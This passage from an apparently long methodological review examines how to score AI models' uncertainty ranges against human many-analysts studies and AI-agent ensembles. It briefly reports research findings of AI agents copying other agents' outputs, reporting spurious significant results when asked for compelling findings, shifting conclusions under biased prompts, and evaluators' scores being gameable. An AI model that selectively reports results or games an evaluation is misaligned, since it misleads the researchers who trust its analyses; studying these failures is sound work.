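The size of this error needs careful interpretation, because the payment rule did not reward teams for reporting their expected value of the standard deviation. A prediction $r$ earned the prize if the actual value lay between $\tfrac23 r$ and $2r$, so the best prediction was the one whose interval was most likely to contain that value. Suppose a team gave a 70% chance to a standard deviation of 10 and a 30% chance to one of 5,000, because somebody might make an enormous mistake. Predicting the expected value, 1,507, would never win, while predicting 10 would win 70% of the time. A team that expected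 occasional absurd results could therefore still have good reason to report a small number.

Outliers only partly explain why most teams predicted too little spread. Menkveld and colleagues also compared the predictions with the standard deviation after removing the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates, or about four teams at each end. For five of the six hypotheses, at least three quarters of the teams had predicted less than this smaller figure. They say in hindsight that they should have asked teams to predict the interquartile range as well.

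The decision about negative revenue suggests one reason for the underestimate. As Menkveld and colleagues point out, each team may have thought there was only one way to calculate a percentage change from a negative number. An analyst who doesn't notice a choice can't expect others to make it differently. The same could happen with a model that reasons through a single analysis and then adds a margin for error.

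These predictions are a limited human benchmark for a model. The teams predicted only one measure of spread, rather than a distribution or an interval, and nobody asked them where the estimates would centre. A model could also beat them too easily on the raw standard deviation, since it would only have to assume that a few teams will report absurd estimates. It would be fairer to ask researchers and the model for the same quantiles and use the interval score for both.

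### Forecasting conclusions instead of numbers

Some projects report mainly whether each team found support for a hypothesis. In a brain-imaging study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, which Gould and colleagues summarise, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on scans of 108 people. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. The choice of software and degree of smoothing explained some of the differences, but a substantial part remained unexplained.

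A model can forecast the share of analysts who will support a claim, and the evaluator can use the Brier score to compare that forecast with each analyst's answer. The 504 reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues show how hard it is to do better than a base rate. In 74% of them, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original authors. In another 24%, the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2%, the opposite effect. Always forecasting 74% agreement would give a Brier score of 0.194 on these data.

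The most useful simple predictor of agreement is whether the study was an experiment. Analysts agreed with the original conclusion in 82% of reanalyses of experiments and 69% of reanalyses of observational studies. A forecaster who predicted these two rates would have a Brier score of 0.190, a skill of about 2%. Academic discipline and sample size made little visible difference. To show more skill than this, the model would have to use the details of each claim and dataset.

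### One distribution or several

The proofs for the CRPS hold even if the analysts differ from one another and their estimates are correlated, and heavy tails don't change the best report as long as the expected score is finite. But the proofs don't show that the next group of analysts will produce the same distribution of estimates. The spread changed with feedback in the finance project and with the instructions in the economics project, and the typical effect size differed between published authors and reanalysts of the same data. The distribution of estimates for a question therefore depends on how analysts are recruited, instructed and reviewed. Within one such procedure, it is reasonable to treat the estimates as a sample.

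An evaluator can make the target definite by telling the model, before it reports a range, who will do the analyses, what they will be allowed to read, whether they can revise, and what happens to extreme or unusable results. A model that has to guess these details may give an honest range that is too wide or too narrow for reasons unrelated to the data.

The projects also differ in what they can test. The ecologists aimed for at least 12 teams for each of their two datasets, enough to show that the variance of the effects was above zero. But with 12 normally distributed estimates, the standard error of the variance is still 43% of the variance itself. The estimates from the 164 finance teams give a much more precise measure of the spread, but all the teams worked on one market, and a model that misjudges that market will be wrong on several hypotheses at once.

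The 100 reanalysed studies have only five analysts each, compared with 29 in the soccer study, but they cover many more questions. If the analysts' errors around the model's centre have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, five analysts count as about 1.7 independent outcomes and 29 analysts as about 1.9. For judging whether a model's ranges are centred correctly, the 100 studies therefore give about as much information as 86 projects the size of the soccer study. Five estimates are too few to show much about the spread in any one study, but pooling the pairwise comparisons over all the studies would give a usable average. Aczel and colleagues could compare only 396 of the 504 reanalyses with an original effect on a common scale. They could not convert some kinds of result, such as those from logistic regression. Since the results are now public, this collection is better suited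 to developing a scoring method than to testing a model that may have been trained on them.

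## Experiments with AI systems as analysts

Human many-analysts projects are slow and rare, and models may have read their results. AI agents can repeat an analysis hundreds of times for little money. The 150 agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human finance project took the equivalent of 27 years of work. A model could run many analyses and report the spread of their estimates as its range, or an evaluator could use AI analysts' estimates in place of human ones. Both uses assume that AI analysts differ from one another in much the same way as human analysts.

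### How far AI analysts disagree

The 150 agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; 100 used the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 used Opus 4.6. They tested six hypotheses in the style of the finance project, using ten years of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each agent worked in an isolated container, because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' outputs. The table gives the interquartile ranges of the agents' estimates, in percent per year.

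| Trend | All agents | Choice that explained most of the variance | Agents who made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed measure | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 0.005 to 0.12 |
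| Price impact | 10.34 | Type of measure | 1.35 to 2.59 |

(The last row leaves out a group of six agents that used an unusual measure.)

The agents don't converge on one best analysis, but for trading volume, nearly all the disagreement comes from one ambiguity in the question. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. The interquartile range is almost exactly as large as the gap between these two estimates because 60 of the 150 agents counted shares. If fewer than a quarter had done so, both quartiles would have fallen in the dollar group, and the interquartile range would probably have been a fraction of a point. The mean absolute difference is less sensitive to how the agents split. It would fall from about 5.1 to 3.4 if the share-counting group shrank from 40% to 20%.

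### What AI analysts leave out

All 150 agents estimated the trend by fitting a regression line. None averaged relative changes, whereas 58% of the human finance teams did. The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked for an average yearly change and a test against no change, which suggests a regression. The agents also analysed different data from the human teams, so the two sets of interquartile ranges aren't directly comparable.

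In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions that the 164 human teams had received and ran the code it wrote on the same futures data. The AI estimates were much less spread out than the human ones. The two sets also centred on different values for the hypotheses that left the most to the analyst's discretion. For most of the six hypotheses, statistical tests rejected the idea that the human and AI estimates came from the same distribution.

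Huang and colleagues traced the differences to particular choices. The AI analysts mostly fitted a linear trend to the raw levels, almost never used daily data, and rarely removed outliers, settlement weeks or the periods around the market's open and close. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. Restricting the comparison to the best human work hardly changed the result, so careless human teams don't explain the gap.

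The title puts "errors" in quotation marks because Huang and colleagues take no position on which side is right. Averaging relative changes produced absurd trends in the finance project, so an AI analyst that avoids this method may be doing better research. But a model that forecast the human teams' estimates from such analyses would miss a method that most teams used.

GPT-5.2's training data might have included material about the human project, but when Huang and colleagues gave the model the first halves of several paragraphs from the published paper, it didn't reproduce the rest. They argue that any remembered details would probably have made its choices more like the human teams', so the true gap could be larger.

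The evidence from political science is more mixed. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, repeated a project in which 73 human teams had used survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 twenty times each, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. For four of the seven outcomes, including support for job creation and for pensions, the distribution of estimates did not differ significantly between agent and human teams in seven of the eight comparisons. For the other three, housing, health care and a combined scale, Claude Code's estimates were significantly less spread out than the human teams' estimates.

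The tails differed more. Giving each team or run equal weight, 19.4% of human estimates were significantly positive, compared with 15.8% for Codex and 3.8% for Claude Code. The shares of significantly negative estimates were similar, at 22.1% for the human teams, 23.4% for Codex and 19.3% for Claude Code. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, about three times as many as either of the others, but still largely missed the positive results. Trying many specifications therefore doesn't guarantee a range as wide as the human one. The agents could also search the web, where the original study is easy to find, so its published results may partly explain the agreement on the other outcomes.

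### What moves the AI range

The measures that agents choose depend heavily on the language model. In the experiment with 150 Claude agents, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. A further 35 agents ran on Codex with the same instructions. Their median trend in quoted spreads was −6.2% a year, the same as for the Claude agents. But 34 of the 35 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume was 1.7, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents.

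Prompts can also shift the results. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four language models. They fixed the quantity to be estimated in advance, so different interpretations of the question can't explain much of the spread. They gave each agent one of five personas, ranging from one that doubted the hypothesis to one explicitly encouraged to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

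An AI auditor reviewed every run and rejected 57% of those with the most aggressive persona and 21% of those with the sceptical one. This narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. An audit therefore offers some protection against a loaded prompt, but it is also another choice that affects which estimates end up in the ensemble.

Two experiments on the immigration data found different effects of telling agents that they held a political opinion. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the difference between human teams with opposing views. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy and that they favoured tougher immigration laws. The average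 estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

The procedures may explain this. Miao and colleagues' agents fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with a reminder of their opinion each time, and then picked one of the hundred as their result. The two groups barely differed in the first round, but the gap grew over the later rounds and again at the final choice. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide any bias in the choice of a single result. When they told Claude Code to select results that fitted the hypothesis, its estimates again changed little, but the share of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. Such an instruction would therefore greatly change the results used to score forecasts of conclusions, but barely change those used to score forecasts of the underlying estimates.

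AI analysts can also select results without any stated opinion. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Four agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would find one 5% of the time.

Letting agents read one another's top-rated work reduces the spread of their estimates, but much of the reduction comes from imitation. In the 150-agent experiment, written reviews by other agents left the interquartile ranges almost unchanged, although 42% of the agents changed their measure. Reading the five top-rated reports then shrank the range by 80% to 99% within the groups of measures on which agents were converging. However, 87% of the agents measuring trading volume in dollars switched to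 shares, while 68% of those measuring it in shares switched to dollars, and no analytical argument could justify both changes.

### The m-value and the agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues also turned their agents' analyses into a yardstick for human results. Their *m-value* measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. If $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those alternatives and $t$ is the reported result, then

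$$m(t)=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t),\;\Pr(T\ge t)\}.$$

For example, if 1.5% of the alternative analyses give a result at or below the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. Unlike a p-value, which is based on hypothetical new data analyzed the same way, the m-value is based on alternative analyses of the same data. It therefore depends on which analyses one counts as alternatives and how often each occurs.

The *agentic bootstrap* uses AI agents to produce the alternative analyses. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) with each of three personas: pro-immigration, anti-immigration, and neutral. The agents logged all of the roughly 6,000 specifications they tried. A second AI agent corrected faulty standard errors and other mistakes, and a third, from a different company, rejected analyses with major errors, which left 4,392. The whole set cost about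 $100.

Miao and colleagues compared the results using the Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. The middle 95% of the agents' analyses ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a strongly negative or a clearly positive effect. The middle 95% of effect estimates spanned 0.040, compared with 0.014 for the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so analytic variation was considerably larger than sampling error for this question.

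They then computed m-values for 897 estimates from 42 human teams. If the human estimates were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and 1.8% had an m-value below 0.01. A reference set built with Codex and GPT-5.4 classified 93% of the human estimates the same way at the 0.05 level.

For reported ranges, this would be called a coverage test. An interval that should have contained 95% of the human estimates contained 86.5%. The m-value is also a kind of rank. It combines the two ends of a rank histogram, so the excess of small m-values corresponds to a U-shaped histogram.

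### Selective reporting or too narrow a range

Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting, in which human teams tried many analyses and reported unusual ones. They point out that 40% of the significant human results had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it both had too many results in the tails.

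But a forecast that is too narrow would also produce a U-shaped rank histogram. On this reading, nothing is wrong with the human estimates, and the AI analysts failed to cover the methods that human analysts use.

The comparison of significant results doesn't help much to decide between the two explanations. Any result in the outer 5% has a Z-statistic below −5.3 or above 2.9, so it is almost certainly significant. The percentages therefore imply that about 34% of the human results were significant, compared with 30% of the agents'. Human teams were hardly more likely to report a significant result, but their significant results were more extreme. Teams looking only for significance would tend to stop just past the usual threshold of about 2, so selective reporting explains the difference only if teams preferred unusually strong results.

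Several features of the comparison favour the rival reading. Miao and colleagues left out the human teams with moderate views but kept the neutral agents, which could make the human results look more extreme. They corrected the agents' standard errors but took the human teams' Z-statistics as reported. If some teams used standard errors that were too small, their Z-statistics would be extreme even if their estimates were ordinary. The agents were also told to vary seven kinds of choice. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) warn that such fixed lists miss real decisions, and note that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside the list used to classify them.

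About 20% of the human estimates came from types of statistical method that the agents never used. These missing methods alone are unlikely to explain the whole excess. If the other 80% of estimates were ordinary draws from the agents' distribution, nearly half of the estimates from the missing methods would have to lie in the outer 5% of that distribution to account for it.

The agents' distribution seems to have had too few moderately extreme results rather than too few very extreme ones. The AI range is therefore not too narrow by a constant factor. If both distributions were normal, the human spread would have to be about 31% larger than the AI spread to put 13.5% of the human estimates in the outer 5% of the AI distribution. About 5% of the human estimates would then fall in the outer 1%, but only 1.8% did. The agents also produced some very extreme results, so one human analysis with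 a Z-statistic of −12.2 still had an m-value of 0.03.

The 897 estimates also contain less information than 897 independent ones would, because each team contributed an average of about 21. If estimates from the same team have a correlation of 0.5, the full set contains about as much information as 80 independent estimates. The excess would still be about 3.5 standard errors, which is probably not due to chance but is far weaker evidence than the reported p-values of less than one in a billion.

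The finance project provides the best independent evidence for the rival reading. Menkveld and colleagues' reruns of the human teams' methods reproduced the wide spread without any selection of results. GPT-5.2's estimates from the same data had a narrower spread because it made a narrower set of choices. This shows that AI ranges can be too narrow to match the spread of human analysts' estimates even when nobody reports selectively. It doesn't rule out selective reporting in the immigration project, where political opinions were more likely to matter.

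Rerunning the analyses on shuffled data would separate the explanations. Miao and colleagues already shuffled one version of the dataset by randomly reassigning the immigration figures, which removed any real link with social attitudes. One could run the human teams' archived code and the agents' code on many such versions. The teams chose their specifications on the real data, so any advantage from picking favourable results should vanish. If the human teams' Z-statistics still spread more widely than the agents', the cause must be the methods or standard errors; if not, selection would be the better explanation.

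The human teams' plans allow a second test of whether selection after seeing the results caused the excess. Alizadeh and colleagues report that teams registered their designs beforehand and then ran about 1.8 times as many specifications as planned. If selection was the cause, the excess should be concentrated in the unplanned specifications.

A more direct method is available for AI analysts. Gunsilius and colleagues reset an agent and run it again on random subsamples of the data. They then divide how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it chooses that analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the p-value by this ratio corrects for the selection. If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looks favourable as it is overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. This method requires an analyst who can forget the first attempt,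 so it doesn't work for human teams.

### When language models disagree but people don't

A model could also report a wide range whenever language models give different answers. In a related test, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked language models from seven companies to score 1,946 question-and-answer sessions from earnings calls on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and political risk. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was only 0.52.

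Disagreement among the models was not significantly related to the spread of analysts' later forecasts, to the errors in those forecasts, or to trading volume, bid–ask spreads or price volatility around the announcement. One would expect such relationships if the models disagreed because a company's statements were ambiguous, since financial analysts and investors should then disagree more as well. On average, only 34% of the variation in scores reflected agreement among the models about how the calls differed. The rest came from a model's general tendency to score high or low and from its particular reaction to each call.

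Explicit rules didn't solve the problem. When the prompt included instructions to count certain kinds of words and divide by the length of the text, the average correlation fell to 0.23.

This evidence about analyst ensembles is indirect, because the models scored texts instead of carrying out whole analyses, and financial analysts forecast earnings rather than judge how uncertain a manager sounds. The evidence is still a reason to test whether AI disagreement predicts human disagreement before using it to set the width of a range.

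### Using AI analyses to forecast human ones

A model that samples its own analyses and reports their spread gives an honest account of what similar AI analysts would find, but that range can be too narrow as a forecast of human estimates. Running more analyses doesn't fix this, because it only measures the same distribution more precisely. The fair CRPS doesn't fix it either, because it corrects only for the number of estimates in the model's list.

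The model can do better by using its analyses as evidence about the human estimates instead of copying their range. Suppose 58% of human analysts use a method that raises the estimate by one unit, no AI analyst uses it, and all analysts otherwise agree. A range copied from the AI analyses is then at an integrated quadratic distance of $0.58^2$, or about 0.34, from the human distribution. If the model puts 30% of the probability on the higher value to allow for methods its analyses may have missed, the distance falls to about 0.08. To do this in general, the model has to learn from past human projects which methods AI analysts tend to omit, and there are few such projects.

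### Who chooses the AI analysts

When AI analysts form the target, the choice of language models and prompts influences which reported range scores best. The trading-volume estimates show how large this influence can be. Suppose every analyst finds either 6.1 or −4.6. In one ensemble, 60% of the estimates are 6.1, roughly as with the Claude agents, and in a second, 1 in 35 are, as with Codex. A range that matches either ensemble perfectly is at a distance of 3.5 from the other. Switching ensembles could therefore reverse the ranking of two models even if their reports stayed the same.

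The evaluator's choice of persona can also affect how a forecast of the analysts' conclusions scores. If a forecast exactly matched the share of supporting analyses under one of Bertran and colleagues' extreme personas, but the evaluator used the opposite persona, the forecast would lose between 0.12 and 0.44 on the Brier score.

The CRPS remains proper in all these cases, but an honest forecast of the ensemble may be of little use for predicting other analysts' estimates. This matters most when the AI analysts are closely related to the model being scored. If an evaluator uses Opus agents to produce the target for market efficiency, the agents will probably all use variance ratios. A scored model from the same family that samples its own analyses will use them too, and will get an excellent score whether or not human analysts would agree.

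Training would make this worse if the same developer controlled both the scored model and the AI analysts. The lowest possible average CRPS falls as the analysts' estimates move closer together, so the developer could improve the score just by making the analysts agree. Scoring with the integrated quadratic distance removes this particular incentive.

Having agents list every defensible choice, instead of sampling whole analyses, makes the results depend less on chance but no less on the language model. The second part of *When AI Analysts Disagree* takes this approach with ten published papers. One agent lists the possible choices, another rejects invalid ones, and a script runs a grid of the rest. When an OpenAI model repeated the process, it gave the same verdict as the first run on 221 of 334 matched options. For one paper, 10% of the specifications in the first run's grid supported the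 published conclusion, compared with 46% in the OpenAI model's grid, because the OpenAI model had never proposed a control for existing trends.

An evaluator can limit the influence of these choices by fixing and publishing the models and prompts before receiving any range, and by excluding models related to the one being scored. Scoring the range separately against each company's agents would show whether a ranking depends on one company's agents. But even if the rankings all agreed, they could still differ from a ranking based on human analysts' estimates. Claude agents always fitted a regression line in the 150-agent experiment, and GPT-5.2 mostly did so on the human teams' own data, so mixing the two would not have restored the method that most of those teams used.

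### Whether anyone has run the full test

The full test would score a language model's reported range against human analysts' estimates with a proper scoring rule, and use the result to rank or train models. None of the experiments described here does this, though others may have. Huang and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues test whether human and AI estimates have the same distribution. Miao and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using the AI distribution to judge human results.

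The parts of this method exist separately. Developers have trained language models with proper scores on the outcomes of real events. Early rounds of the competition on annotators' disagreement used a proper score to compare systems with several human judgments per item, but the annotators labelled short texts and did not analyse data.

A first ranking would need little new work. The immigration project has estimates from 73 human teams, and Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have all analysed its data, so an evaluator could compute the average CRPS of each model's estimates against the human ones. The evaluator could do the same for GPT-5.2 and several other OpenAI models with the finance project. The ranking would be weak because the models worked under different prompts, two of them could look up the published study, and both projects were public before the models existed. Two projects are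 also far fewer than the roughly 20 needed in the earlier example to tell an honest range from one that left out the uncertainty about the centre.

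## Whether matching the analysts means being right

Such a ranking would show which model best predicts what human teams report. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues proved that, under a proper score, a model's best report is the probability distribution it assigns to the next analyst's estimate. That distribution can be very different from the one it assigns to the quantity itself.

### A mistake that most analysts share

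Suppose a dataset contains a block of duplicated records. Analysts who remove them find an odds ratio of 1, and those who overlook them find 2. A model detects the duplicates and assigns 100% probability to 1 being correct, but it predicts that 80% of analysts will miss them. The table gives the CRPS (lower is better).

| Reported range | Expected CRPS against an analyst | CRPS against the correct value |
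|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 20% at 1, 80% at 2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| All at 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The model's best-scoring report puts 80% of its weight on a number the model has identified as wrong. This is honest if the evaluator asked what analysts would find. But a second model that missed the duplicates and puts all its weight on 2 scores 0.20, which is better than the 0.80 for a model that reports only the correct value. Recruiting more analysts would give a more precise estimate of the share who make the mistake, but it would not change the ranking.

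### Narrower or wider than the uncertainty about the truth

Analysts can also agree closely on a very uncertain estimate, because they all use the same data. Suppose a small study gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.2, and the analysts' choices make their estimates vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05. An accurate 80% interval for their estimates extends 0.06 on either side of the centre. If sampling error is the only other source of doubt, the true effect lies inside that interval about 25% of the time. An 80% interval for the true effect would have to be four times as wide.

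Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, point out that running one climate model 30 times on the same scenario gives the same answer 30 times, whether the model is good or bad. Similarly, 30 runs of an AI analyst that always chooses the same method would be no more informative than one.

Coding errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a dataset is large enough to make sampling error negligible, and the correct estimate is 1. If one analyst in ten codes the outcome backwards and reports −1, the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.6. To match the analysts, a model that is sure the effect is positive should still put 10% of its report on −1. The finance team's estimate of a decline of more than six million percent a year enormously widened the spread of the analysts' estimates but added no information about trading costs.

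A reported range can therefore match the spread of the analysts' estimates exactly and still be too narrow or too wide for the true value. Multiplying every range by the same factor would not correct both the ranges that are too narrow and those that are too wide.

### A system trained on experts' disagreement

Sea-ice charts can be used to test what a system learns from this kind of target. Analysts at national ice services outline areas of similar ice on satellite images and record each area's ice concentration, the share of the surface that ice covers, as an interval such as 40–60%. For *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets*, Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues (2026) collected 404 satellite scenes from 2025. Two agencies had charted 364 of them, and three had charted the other 40. The agencies were the Danish and Canadian ice services, the US National Ice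 Center and the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA.

For each pixel, they treated every agency's interval as a uniform distribution and combined these distributions with equal weight. They then trained a neural network to predict the combined distribution by minimising the Cramér (integrated quadratic) distance. About 83% of the variance in these targets came from differences between agencies, and 17% from the width of the individual intervals.

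The network's output was a mixture of two Beta distributions, which are flexible curves on the range from 0 to 100%. Two are necessary because agencies sometimes report intervals that don't overlap. In one such case, a single Beta distribution put 61% of its probability in the gap between the intervals, compared with 20% for the mixture.

Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues then asked what the network's uncertainty was useful for. The table shows how strongly several networks' uncertainty, measured by entropy, correlated with the agencies' disagreement and with each network's own error on 81 test scenes.

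| Training target | Correlation with disagreement | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of one agency's interval | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Average midpoint of all agencies | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood of each agency's interval, single Beta | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Combined distribution, two Betas | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Combined distribution, two Betas, added loss terms | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The networks whose uncertainty followed the agencies' disagreement were poor at flagging their own errors, and the uncertainty of the network that flagged errors best was almost unrelated to that disagreement. Someone would choose the third network to find predictions to distrust, but the last to find where a second expert might give another answer. The correlations of 0.14 and 0.18 varied a lot between training runs (standard deviations 0.29 and 0.20), so their exact values mean little, but both are far below 0.83.

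However, the third network also learned from every agency's interval, so the difference must come from its loss function and simpler output. Nobody had measured the ice itself, so the study defined error as the distance between a network's prediction and the average midpoint of the agencies' intervals. If all the agencies put the concentration too high, a network that predicted it correctly would still be counted as wrong. The study shows that a network's uncertainty can match the experts' disagreement without matching its error in predicting their average. It doesn't show whether that uncertainty matches the network's error in predicting the actual ice concentration.

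An earlier study, *Accuracy and inter-analyst agreement of visually estimated sea ice concentrations* (Cheng, Casati and colleagues, 2020), compared the estimates of eight analysts at the Canadian Ice Service with an outside standard, the concentrations a computer calculated by segmenting the images, as well as with the group's most common answer. The analysts tended to overestimate. A network trained to reproduce their charts would learn to overestimate too, and would still score well, with a low Cramér distance.

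#### What the added loss terms do

The Cramér distance depends only on the combined distribution, so the network can't learn from it which part of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. A broad hump could be a single wide component or two narrower ones side by side. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues therefore split both the variance of the labels and the variance of the prediction in the same way.

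Suppose one agency reports 20–40% and another 60–80%. The midpoints, 30% and 70%, have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is the disagreement between agencies. Each interval is 20 points wide, and a uniform distribution of that width has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which is the imprecision within each label. In the network's mixture, the corresponding quantities are the spread between the means of the two Beta components, $s_b$, and the average spread within them, $s_w$. If $t_b$ and $t_w$ are the values from the labels, the new loss is approximately

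$$\text{Cramér distance}+\lambda_w\,|s_w-t_w|+\lambda_b\,|s_b-t_b|.$$

The last term applies only to pixels that at least two agencies charted.

Without the added terms, the spread between components had a correlation of only 0.11 with the disagreement between agencies and 0.64 with error. With both weights at 1, these correlations became 0.50 and 0.23. Predictions of the average hardly changed, missing by an average of 5.6 percentage points instead of 5.7. Raising both weights to 3 barely changed the correlation with disagreement (0.51), but it increased the average miss to 6.6 points and made the correlation with error slightly negative.

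A good CRPS doesn't show whether a language model has broken down its uncertainty correctly. A model might attribute most of its range to analytic choices and the rest to doubt about the centre, and it would get the same score if it had those shares reversed. The pairwise loss described earlier scores the spread within a study directly.

#### A synthetic test and a change of agencies

The underlying amount of disagreement in real charts is unknown, so the study also used artificial data in which the researchers had set it. The network received a feature that indicated the disagreement exactly, indicated it with noise, or was pure noise. Its predictions correlated with the true disagreement at 1.00, 0.59 and roughly 0 respectively, about as well as each feature allowed, with or without the added terms.

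The added terms did change the share of total variance that the network attributed to disagreement, which was 83% when the feature was exact and 95% when it was pure noise. So a network with no information about where experts disagreed attributed nearly all its uncertainty to their disagreement. An evaluator shouldn't take such a percentage as evidence of insight unless the predicted disagreement also rises and falls with the actual disagreement.

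The network's uncertainty estimates transferred poorly from one group of experts to another. When it was trained on Danish and National Ice Center charts and predicted Canadian and NOAA ones, the correlation with disagreement was at most 0.15 for its total uncertainty and at most 0.20 for the part meant to represent disagreement. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty reflects the charting conventions of the agencies in the training data. Canadian and NOAA charts also differ by less than one percentage point on average where they overlap, compared with eight points for the Danish and National Ice Center charts, so there may have been less disagreement to predict.

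Transfer over time worked better, but for a reason that weakens the case for the added terms. Networks trained only on National Ice Center charts from 2018 to 2024 had no examples of disagreement between agencies to learn from. On the 2025 scenes, the spread between their components still had a correlation of 0.52 or 0.53 with that disagreement, slightly higher than for the network trained on it. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect which places are hard to chart, which is useful, rather than how particular experts differ.

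*Uncertainty-Aware Sea-Ice Type Mapping with Multiple Ice Charts* (2026) found a similar pattern when networks predicted the ice's stage of development instead of its concentration. The networks' uncertainty had a correlation of up to 0.70 with disagreement near the ice edge, but of at most 0.26 over all the data. The paper also cautions that agreement between two services is weak evidence that a pixel is unambiguous.

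### Treating the analysts as noisy instruments

Weather forecasters have a milder version of the problem, because thermometer and radar readings contain errors. According to Ferro's *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (2017), a proper score then rewards good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and can give a better score to the forecaster who is worse at predicting the truth. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that the noise usually also rewards wider forecasts.

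Ferro's remedy is an error-corrected score, whose average over the possible measurement errors equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, write it out for the logarithmic score. If the forecast is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the observation $y$ is the truth plus independent normal noise with variance $\omega^2$, the corrected score is

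$$\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2-\omega^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi.$$

Noise raises the expected squared error by $\omega^2$, and the correction subtracts that amount. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the truth and the noise each have variance 1, the forecaster gets the best expected ordinary score by reporting a variance of 2. With the corrected score, the best report is a variance of 1, which matches the forecaster's uncertainty about the truth.

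Naveau and Bessac propose another correction, which averages the ordinary score over the true values that the observation makes plausible. It has the same expected value and varies less from case to case, but the evaluator needs to know the distributions of both the truth and the noise. For the CRPS, *Properization* (2018) supports the simpler remedy mentioned earlier for weather ensembles, which is to add the known noise to the forecast before scoring it. An honest report about the truth then has the best expected score.

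All these methods require the evaluator to know how large the errors are. With analysts, the evaluator can estimate only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose each estimate is the truth plus a shared error and an individual error, each with variance 1, and the model's uncertainty about the truth also has variance 1. The evaluator can estimate the variance of the individual errors by comparing pairs of analysts, but the shared error cancels. Even after the evaluator corrects for the individual errors, the best-scoring report has variance 2 instead of 1. If the shared error is instead a constant shift of one unit, the best-scoring report has the right variance, but its centre is one unit off.

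The same limit applies to forecasts of whether a claim is true. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to score such forecasts against an unreliable yes-or-no verdict with known error rates. Suppose analysts find an effect in 90% of cases where there is one and in 30% of cases where there isn't. If a model gives the effect a 50% chance of being real, that implies a 60% chance that an analyst will find it. Scored directly against the analyst's verdict, the model would do best to report 60%. Correcting the score for the error rates makes 50% the best report again.

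But the correction fails badly if a particular dataset has a trap that leads 80% of analysts to find a nonexistent effect. Because the correction assumes a false-positive rate of 30%, the findings beyond that rate count as evidence of a real effect. A model then scores best by reporting 83%, even if it has conclusive evidence that there is no effect. If analysts would find an effect 80% of the time whether or not it existed, their verdicts would contain no information about whether it was real, and no correction could work.

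### Around the truth or alongside it

Climate scientists have argued for years about how an ensemble relates to the truth. Their ensembles resemble an analyst ensemble more than a weather ensemble does, because different research groups build different climate models of the same planet but share theories and computer code. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) sets out the two main positions. In the truth-centred view, each climate model's result is the truth plus its own error. In the exchangeable view, the results and the truth scatter around some other centre, so the truth is like one more member of the ensemble.

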